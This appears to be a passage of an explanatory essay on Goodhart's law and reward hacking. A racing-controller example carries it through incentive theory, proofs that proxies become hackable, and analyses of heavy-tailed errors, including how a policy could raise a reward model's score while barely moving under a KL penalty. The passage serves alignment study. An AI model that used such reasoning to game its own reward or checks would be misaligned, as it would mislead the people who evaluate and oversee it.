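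Suppose a unit of either task is worth 1. If a unit of the measured task displaces none of the unmeasured task, the best incentive is 1. It falls to 0.5 if half a unit is displaced, and to zero if a whole unit is. If the unmeasured task is instead worth 3 per unit and half a unit is displaced, the formula gives −0.5, so the employer would want to charge the worker for measured output. A worker who can freely lower the measured result would do so to avoid the charge, so the best available choice is to offer no incentive. That can be the best choice even when the measure is perfectly accurate and the measured task is valuable. When the two tasks make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best incentive is stronger than it would be for the measured task alone.

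Measurement error weakens the incentive further. A noisy measure turns part of the wage into a gamble, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. If $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error, the employer divides the expression above by

$$1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \frac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right),$$

where $C_{11}$ does for task 1 what $C_{22}$ does for task 2.

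In the most extreme case, a building contractor finds an hour of any task equally tiring. The client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without those is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will happily do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the contractor willingly works that long and doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the client can ask for a sensible mixture. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on it more rewarding than an hour spent on anything else, so the contractor puts all their effort into punctuality and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, so the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentives.

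Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered the care of equipment, which is close to the racing example. A worker who uses the employer's machine has little reason to look after it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the machine bears the cost of wearing it out. Strong pay for output is then safer, and also necessary, because the owner might otherwise underuse the machine to preserve it. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence comes from existing studies of business practice that weren't designed to test the model. For building contracts, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would void any clause about deadlines.

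The contractor keeps working on a fixed wage because he likes to work up to a point, but a racing controller given the equivalent, the same score for everything it does, learns nothing. Weakening the incentive doesn't help either when the proxy has a single term. Multiplying $\sqrt{x}$ by 0.1 leaves $x = 10$ as the highest-scoring choice, because the controller has no fatigue or taste for work to offset the reward.

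Two of their other ideas apply better here. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict what the worker may do instead of relying on pay. Similarly, a race designer who can't score engine wear can cap engine speed. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong performance pay in the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second.

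A recent extension changes the worker instead of the contract. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) consider a company that pursues both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. Contrary to the usual advice, they show that a manager biased towards impact may be better than one who shares the investors' preferences, because the company can then give stronger incentives for profit. In the racing example, this would mean a driver who likes to look after the car. That preference acts like a weight on care, so the designer doesn't have to write one into the score.

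### Distortion as an angle

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), the economist George Baker described a performance measure by its risk, which comes from noise, and its distortion. Distortion is the angle between the direction of effort that the measure rewards and the direction that the employer values.

A simple version has two kinds of effort, driving skilfully and sparing the car, in amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$. A unit of either is worth 1, so the designer's values form the arrow $f = (1, 1)$. The measure rewards them at the rates in the arrow $g$, and the designer pays a bonus $b$ per unit of the measure. If effort costs the driver $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, the driver chooses $a = bg$. The best bonus, ignoring noise, is

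$$b = \frac{f \cdot g}{g \cdot g} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows. The best achievable surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is then $\cos^2\theta$ of what a perfect measure would give.

| What the measure rewards, $g$ | Angle $\theta$ | Best bonus $b$ | Share of the possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and care equally (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 100% |
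| Skill only (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| Skill, with a small charge for care (1, −0.5) | 72° | 0.4 | 10% |
| Skill, with an equal charge for care (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0% |

Raced distance may resemble the third row, since lifting off the accelerator to spare the engine reduces the distance covered. Doubling every number in $g$ halves the best bonus and leaves the surplus unchanged, so the designer can correct a measure that is too generous overall by changing the bonus. No bonus can correct an arrow that points the wrong way, so in that case the designer needs to add another term.

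In the second row, skill and care don't compete for effort. The driver neglects care because nobody rewards it, but rewarding skill still does some good. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example, the same omission makes every bonus harmful, because a bonus draws all the effort away from the unmeasured task, and the job is worthless if that task isn't done. A designer can't tell from the score whether two tasks compete for effort, or how much neglecting one of them harms the result.

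*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies both economic theories to AI agents. It describes this application as its contribution, on the grounds that the structure of an AI system's performance metric is unusually transparent. The designer of a race score can read every term and weight, while an employer judging a manager often can't. But the formula contains only what the score counts, so transparency helps least with finding a missing term.

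### When can the loss grow without limit?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model that Neth criticised and the exact conditions for unlimited harm. A human gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes people care about, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy. As in Neth's account, each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a shared limit constrains them all. The paper also assumes that increasing any attribute always raises true utility, uses up some of the shared limit, and raises the proxy if the proxy counts that attribute. The robot must eventually raise the proxy to its maximum, or keep raising it for ever if it has no maximum.

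Their central theorem assumes that, for every level $u$, the set of achievable states with true utility of at least $u$ is compact. Here, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above $u$. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any such proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen $u$ or lower.

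The proof starts with the set of achievable states with utility of at least $u$. Because the set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. The new state scores higher than any in the set, so it must lie outside it, with utility below $u$. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually pass the set's highest score, and its utility then stays below $u$. The argument works for every $u$, however low.

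Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the condition fails for some $u$, they can construct a proxy and a path along which the robot pursues the proxy fully while utility keeps returning to at least $u$. Harm is then not guaranteed, but the constructed proxy is a special one, and an ordinary proxy in the same world may still do damage.

The theorem applies to the driver with logarithmic returns if we define the attributes as $p = \ln x$ and $q = \ln y$. Utility is then $p + q$, the shared limit is $e^p + e^q \le 10$, and $q$ has no lower bound. Neth's example of happiness and beauty has the same form, except that it has a lower bound of zero. With square-root returns, care also has a lower bound, so the goal can't fall below 3.16.

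Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts revenue and engagement equally, utility can rise to 20, with all four at 5, before falling to 14.1 at a final state of about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall for every possible pair of attributes in the proxy. The example is milder than the theorem because utility can't fall without limit. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive, so the model's assumptions require a floor of zero for each attribute.

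### Limiting the impact or updating the proxy

Their first remedy is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. For a driver at $x = 2$ and $y = 8$, however, holding care at 8 leaves no effort for raising pace. The rule prevents the fall to 3.16 but also the useful move to 4.47. It also requires the robot to know which attributes to leave alone, although the designer omitted them partly because there were too many to list.

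The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a huge amount of something else for a tiny gain on the proxy before the first check. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as is necessary to increase the proxy.

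The human then chooses attributes by their sensitivity, which is the utility gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on them. At $x = 2$, extra effort adds about 0.35 per unit to the goal if it goes to pace and 0.18 if it goes to care, so pace belongs in the proxy. At $x = 5$ the two sensitivities are equal, and beyond that care has the higher sensitivity. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, small enough changes are sure to improve true utility.

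The checks have to be frequent. Suppose the driver can shift two units of effort between checks. The designer rewards pace at $x = 2$ and again at $x = 4$, finds the driver at $x = 6$, and switches the reward to care, so the driver returns to 4. The goal is 4.45 at both 4 and 6, so little is lost, but the process never settles at 5. With logarithmic returns and a driver who could go from 2 to 9.99 between checks, the first check would come far too late.

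Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the human puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others constant. Under further assumptions of smoothness and diminishing returns, this process converges to the best possible state. But the human must observe the whole state at every check and know which attributes matter most at that moment. A designer who can do this has already solved much of the measurement problem, though ranking attributes near the present state is easier than writing down a complete utility function in advance.

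### Which of these assumptions hold in a race?

The assumption that the proxy has fewer attributes than the goal almost always holds in racing. The assumption of a shared limit holds only in part, because a wrecked car gains no distance. Suppose the car breaks down unless care is at least 1. The highest-scoring choice is then $x = 9$, which raises the goal's value from 3.16 to 4.00. Maximizing the proxy therefore preserves the omitted quantity only up to the level that pace requires, which can be much lower than the level the designer wants.

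Unlimited loss is unrealistic in a simulator, where the worst a controller can do is wreck the car and finish last. The designer can also delete a bad controller and start the next run with a new car. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot changes the world itself, and what it uses up may not be recoverable. A real car with a person in it is closer to their model.

Racing searches don't reliably maximize the proxy either, as the failed training runs in TORCS showed. The two remedies rely on small, smooth changes, but braking a metre later can turn a clean corner into a crash. A designer who updates the score between training runs therefore can't assume that a small adjustment will change the driving only slightly.

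### Can an incomplete objective ever be safe?

Some omissions do no harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that nobody could ever regret optimising. They call two reward functions, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

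If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Moving to a policy that scores higher under one of them never lowers the score under the other, though that score may stay the same. This test is much stricter than the earlier definition of a hackable proxy, which compares only the best policy under the proxy with a reference policy.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or doesn't, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

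| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | A ranking that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe because one missing room can at most cancel the value of one room that the proxy counts. Leaving out both the bedroom and the kitchen is unsafe because together they are worth more than the attic. Skalse and colleagues' rule for this example is roughly that an omission is acceptable as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. A racing score that omits collisions easily fails this test, because a collision matters far more than one metre of distance, which the score still counts.

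The omission in the first row is safe only if the robot is also limited to the eight possible policies. If it could choose rooms at random, it could have a policy that cleans the attic half the time. The proxy would rank that policy above one that always cleans the kitchen, by 0.5 to 0, even though its true value is lower, at 0.5 compared with 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

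The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum. Each action's reward in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of steepest improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour improves one return and worsens the other. When the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, the two directions must be the same, so the rankings are the same everywhere. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this geometry to study when further optimisation becomes harmful.

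The result still holds if we consider only good policies, because the set of all policies that score close to the best still allows small changes in every direction. The set of policies with only a little randomness does too.

Safe proxies are easier to find for a finite list of policies. If the true reward ranks three drivers A, B and C in that order, a proxy that puts A first and ties B with C is different but safe. Skalse and colleagues show that one can generally find such a proxy by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first tie, before any ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. With only two drivers, a proxy that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The same problem arises whenever the policies' frequencies all lie on one line, so the theorem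 needs a condition that excludes that case.

The finite result is of little use to a race designer. It shows that some safe proxy exists for a given list of controllers, but not that raced distance is one. A search also keeps adding controllers to the list, and a proxy that was safe for the first hundred may not be safe once more are added.

### How much does a reversed ranking matter?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". When the proxy score rises and the true value falls, the definition treats a fall of a thousandth of a point the same as a large one. It also counts cases that no search would ever find. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle stop climate change instead, which would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want. This possibility makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody needs to worry about it. Simple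 behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value is more worrying. If it appears early in training, the designer sees both scores improve compared with other behaviour and may trust the proxy for too long.

They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or counting how many pairs of policies the proxy ranks wrongly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition more narrowly, to just two policies: the one that is best under the current proxy and the reference policy. This makes safety achievable, but it doesn't cover the policies the search may pass through on the way.

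Skalse and colleagues also argue that a reward for a narrow task can't be safe with respect to broad human values, and that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability but not the rest, since they themselves stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Nearly every proxy is hackable, so a designer can't use hackability to identify the dangerous ones. Their practical advice, to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation and to check a trained policy before using it, is sensible even without the theorem.

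### When the simulator leaves something out

The omission may be in the simulator's physics instead of the reward function. Suppose the reward function correctly values fast and reliable driving, but the simulator doesn't model tyre wear. A driver who corners aggressively beats a gentle driver in the simulator but loses to the gentle driver on a real track. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward.

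The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because a policy's return isn't a simple weighted sum of the probabilities in the model. Changing how often a car skids at one corner also changes how often it reaches the later ones. The paper instead compares how the two returns respond to small changes in a policy. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, the two models rank a pair of policies differently. The paper uses this to prove a similar impossibility result for large sets of policies, which includes the result about rewards as a special case.

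Simulators are harder to make safe than rewards. Even for a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward different from the true one don't guarantee a safe simulator different from the real environment. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance for small reversals and derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without exceeding it. Errors in a simulator accumulate over a run, so a model that ranks two drivers correctly over one corner may misrank them over fifty laps.

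### From a bad lap to a catastrophe

None of this shows how serious the harm is likely to be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They add that earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, leaves it unclear whether the disastrous scenarios are easy to avoid. They use a model to study when those scenarios are hard to avoid.

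Marklund and colleagues study objectives that score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. They compare an agent that acts at random with an extremely capable agent that optimises an arbitrary objective. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, and it usually achieves nothing, good or bad. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network just falls over. The second would rearrange the world to suit its objective, and most such arrangements would be terrible for people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the outcomes these two agents would produce.

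In practice, a proxy contains some information about what its designer wants. Marklund and colleagues measure that information in bits, and argue that in a complex environment a highly capable agent would need an impractically large amount of it to be safe. The proxy can't contain more bits than the designer supplies, whether by writing a formula or by choosing between pairs of outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

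A missing term can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another with the same score, depending on how much each system can affect. For example, a coding agent might maintain the software for an energy grid and earn reward for few outages and for passing simulated tests. If it were clumsy, it could hardly get a change accepted, let alone damage the grid. A racing controller, however skilful, can affect only one car on one track, so the worst outcome stays small. The argument for catastrophe assumes that the agent can bring about almost any of a vast range of outcomes, and that its objective stays fixed while it does so. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work, a human keeps revising the proxy, which removes the last condition as long as the agent doesn't change the world faster than the human can respond.

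## Why does the intended goal often improve first and then get worse?

As the driver moved effort from sparing the car to going faster, performance on the intended goal improved at first and then got worse, while the proxy kept rising. This is a problem for a designer because the early results look like evidence that the proxy works. Whether performance on the goal later falls, and how far, depends on how the proxy differs from the goal.

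### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant described four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* and later wrote a paper on them with David Manheim. Any of the four can mislead a designer who judges drivers by raced distance.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting the best score partly rewards luck. If a thousand drivers have one run each and the designer picks the one that went furthest, the winner is probably good but probably also had an easy run, so its next run will tend to be shorter. The central banks Goodhart described may have had this problem when they picked the definition of money with the best record.

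Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Skilled drivers cover more distance, but a team can also increase distance by fitting a more powerful engine, which doesn't make its drivers more skilled. The problem doesn't arise if the team only uses distance to choose among its existing drivers, which distinguishes this mechanism from the other three. Garrabrant couldn't think of a good example in AI.

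Extremal Goodhart arises because very high scores can require unusual circumstances. Among ordinary drivers, those who cover more distance are also more skilful, but the longest distances may be possible only for a car that slides along the walls. Garrabrant illustrates this with two correlated quantities and a limit on how far any case can lie from the average. Suppose distance $d$ and skill $s$, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.8, and every possible driver satisfies $d^2 + s^2 \le 25$. Drivers at 2 on distance then average about 1.6 on skill, and drivers at 3 average about 2.4. But a driver at 4 on distance can't be above 3 on skill, one at 4.5 can't be above 2.2, and one at 5, the greatest possible distance, has average skill. If a designer tries more and more drivers and keeps the one with the longest distance, skill therefore tends to rise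 at first, then fall once the limit matters more than the correlation.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. Suppose a supplier wins a contract if its driver covers the most distance in a five-minute test, so it tunes the engine to last only six minutes. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. An ordinary racing controller has no separate goal, so the other mechanisms matter more in a simulator.

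*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional mechanism by far the most benign. It says that if luck is the only problem, the designer should still pick the highest score, because a higher score means a better driver on average. This reasoning holds for only some kinds of luck.

### How much of a high score is luck?

Write a driver's score as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the driver's true quality and $X$ is an error, such as a lucky run. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Quality and luck then contribute equally to the score, so on average each accounts for half of it:

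$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

Drivers who score 6 have an average quality of 3, and those who score 8 have an average quality of 4. Choosing a higher score therefore always helps, even though the score always overstates the driver's quality.

Now suppose that the score has no error in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run a bug adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 to it. This proxy is more accurate than the other one nearly all the time. The table shows the average quality of the top-scoring driver under each kind of error.

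| Drivers tried | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's quality, rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 drivers, the bug probably hasn't appeared, so the winner is the best of the hundred. With 10,000 drivers, about ten have hit the bug, and the winner is the one that gained most from it. That driver is no better on average than one picked at random. The proxy and its errors are the same in every row, and only the amount of selection changes.

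The difference lies in the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error is about a million times less likely to exceed 6 standard deviations than to exceed 3. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, such as 6, however large the error already is. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

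$$e^{tx}\,P(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } t > 0.$$

The bug's bonus has an upper limit, so strictly it isn't heavy-tailed, but over the range in the table it has the same effect.

### Different tails, different outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed several combinations of goal and error. They assumed that the two were independent, kept only the highest-scoring candidates, and made that group smaller and smaller.

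| Goal | Error | Result of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower goal |

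The goal levels off with exponential errors because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If an exponential error exceeds 5, the excess over 5 has the same distribution as the original error. Once the required score is higher than any driver could reach on quality alone, raising it further changes the size of the errors but not the mix of drivers who reach it.

If the probability density of errors falls as a power law, $x^{-\beta}$, then errors that exceed a large value $x$ exceed it by $x/(\beta - 2)$ on average, so the excess grows with $x$. Suppose $\beta = 4$ and the designer keeps drivers who score at least 10. A perfect driver, with a quality of 1, needs an error of at least 9 and exceeds that by 4.5 on average, so its average score is 14.5. A hopeless driver, with a quality of 0, needs an error of at least 10 and exceeds that by 5 on average, so its average score is 15. Among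 the drivers kept, the worse driver therefore scores higher on average.

A high initial correlation between the proxy and the goal does little to prevent this decline. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot of the rise and fall, the correlation across all candidates is more than 0.99. As a rule of thumb, they suggest keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is that correlation. This means keeping nearly half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

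The rule is too strict for many errors. Under normal errors, tighter selection always helps, whatever the correlation. Even under power-law errors, the harm can start much later if the goal also follows a power law. In one example, the rule would stop selection at 1 candidate in 256, but the harm appears only at about 1 in 4 million. A designer therefore needs to know something about the tails as well as the correlation, and tails are hard to estimate because extreme cases are rare.

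They also tried a log-normal error, one whose logarithm is normally distributed, with a goal spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their numerical results suggest that the goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they couldn't prove this and warn that the calculations may be unreliable. The rare bug would eventually produce a second rise too, because with many millions of drivers, many would have bonuses close to the maximum of 1,000, and the winner would again depend on quality.

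The correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers can also be misleading. When goal and error are both normally distributed, this correlation slowly approaches zero, yet the average value of the goal in that group rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore classify outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal. They call the normal case benign because the goal still reaches its maximum. The effect is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scorers. An evenly spread goal with a power-law error is therefore strong by the earlier definition but weak by the later one, because the goal falls back to its average but no lower.

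### General conditions, and a penalty that fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives general conditions for the best and worst cases when errors are independent. Both sets of conditions require quality to have a finite average.

In the good case, quality has no upper limit and

$$\frac{P(X > t+1)}{P(X > t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The average quality of drivers who score at least $t$ then grows without limit as $t$ increases. Normal errors satisfy the condition, but exponential errors don't because their ratio is constant.

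In the bad case, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense. If the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme quality must also be much rarer than extreme error, so that for some $p > 1$

$$\frac{t^p\,P(V > t)}{P(X > t)} \to 0.$$

The average quality of the top scorers then returns to the average of all drivers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only as bad as choosing at random. For independent errors, the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises going "full speed ahead" if the error distribution has a light tail and not optimising too hard if it has a heavy one.

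Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models trained with a reward model. Designers usually subtract a penalty when the trained policy $P$ moves away from the original policy $Q$, in the hope that the reward model is reliable near the behaviour it learned from. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

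which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours outcomes that were rare under the old one.

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can increase its average reward without limit while this penalty stays close to zero. Suppose that under the original policy the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy behaves as before in 99% of runs and gets a reward above 1,000 in the other 1%. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, with a divergence of about 0.15 from the original policy. If the new policy instead gets a reward above 1,000,000 in one run out of 100,000, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 runs are unchanged, so average quality hardly changes if quality is light-tailed. With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence permits only a small gain in reward.

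This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training will more often increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve quality. Training would also rarely encounter an event that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model and 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat with Starling. They also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. They found no string worth exploiting, since a policy that produced the best one in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 in reward, for a divergence of more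 than 13.

The measurements are of the reward, and the error could in principle have a different tail. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. But if these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why training against a reward model can make a language model worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are not independent.

### Errors that depend on quality

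Dependence is also the more likely problem in racing. A car with a top speed of 300 km/h can't cover more than 25 km in five minutes, so without a bug, the errors in raced distance can't be enormous. But the metres a driver gains by cutting corners or pushing rivals aside are not independent of how well it drives.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a quality and an error that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For a high threshold $m$, the average quality of drivers who score above it is approximately

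$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, quality is about 0.8 of the threshold if quality and the error are independent. It falls to 0.71 if $c = 1$, because the error then accounts for more of a high score, and rises to 1 if $c = -1$. The assumption that quality varies more than the error ($a > b$) ensures that $a + c$ is positive, so the score correlates positively with quality before any selection. Under joint normality, average quality then rises linearly with the score, so a proxy that helps at the start always helps.

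Light tails alone don't guarantee this. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and drivers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. All other drivers have no error. A score of 10 then almost always comes from a mediocre driver with a very lucky run, because drivers with a quality of 10 are so rare. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the top scorers approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre drivers with a quality just below 1 need the least luck. Their point still holds, because the designer ends up with mediocre drivers however strict the selection becomes.

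In the worst case, stricter selection on a proxy can make the intended goal worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an error that has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail where quality is lower. In racing, that would mean that worse drivers have more freak results. Strict selection would then favor those drivers, and the average quality of the drivers selected would fall towards minus infinity. A designer who checked only the average and spread of the errors at each level of quality would not detect the problem.

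Majka and El-Mhamdi give another constructed case, in which quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and large errors go with low quality. If the error follows a power law with density falling as $x^{-b}$ and smallest value $\eta$, the average quality of candidates who score above $m$ is approximately $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$. At $m = 10\eta$, that is 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.001 for $b = 4$. The lighter tail lowers average quality more, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. However, changing $b$ also changes how strongly a given error points to low quality, so the result shows that we can't predict the outcome from the tails alone, not that lighter tails are generally worse.

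A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such an error might arise. A program recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift towards what the program has already shown. The proxy and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the two had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, gave a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that was best for the user.

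El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation isn't compelling evidence that this happens in practice. Their formula also makes extreme values likely. A recommendation that matches the user's taste exactly adds 100,000 to satisfaction, while one that misses by 0.1 adds about 100. A small mistake about the user's tastes can therefore produce a very large error in the score.

### Reaching the edge of what is possible

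The goal can rise and then fall even when luck plays no part and every measurement is exact. Suppose a designer scores drivers on distance, $x$, and clean driving, $y$. The achievable scores fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 6), (6, 6) and (8, 0). The intended goal is $x + y$, but the designer gives clean driving too little weight and uses the proxy $x + 0.2y$.

The search starts from a driver at (2, 2) and uses steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first, it adds 0.2 to clean driving for every 1 it adds to distance. At (7, 3) it reaches the region's right-hand edge, which runs from (6, 6) to (8, 0). Along that edge, each extra unit of distance reduces clean driving by 3. The proxy gains 1 from the added distance and loses only 0.6 from the reduced clean driving, so the search continues to (8, 0).

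| Driver | Distance $x$ | Clean driving $y$ | Proxy $x + 0.2y$ | Goal $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| On reaching the edge | 7 | 3 | 7.6 | 10 |
| End of the search | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Best possible | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 12 |

Until it reaches the edge, the search improves both distance and clean driving, even though clean driving has a fifth of its proper weight. A designer checking the results at that stage would see no conflict between the two. On the last stretch, the search lowers the goal by 2 points to raise the proxy by 0.4.

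Under the earlier definition, which compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy, the proxy is hackable if the reference is the driver at (7, 3). It isn't hackable if the reference is the starting driver, because the final driver is still twice as good as that one. Even stopping at the best moment would give the designer only 10 of the possible 12 points, because steepest ascent on this proxy never passes near (6, 6).

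If the weight on clean driving is $w$, each unit of distance gained along the right-hand edge changes the proxy by $1 - 3w$. This change is positive when $w$ is below 1/3, so the search moves down the edge to (8, 0). It is negative when $w$ is above 1/3, so the search ends at (6, 6). The table also gives the angle between the proxy and the goal, treating each as an arrow whose coordinates are its weights.

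| Weight $w$ | Angle to the goal | Goal on reaching the edge | Where the search ends | Goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 9.3 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 0.2 | 34° | 10.0 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 0.3 | 28° | 10.3 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 0.4 | 23° | 10.6 | (6, 6) | 12 |
| 1 | 0° | 12.0 | (6, 6) | 12 |

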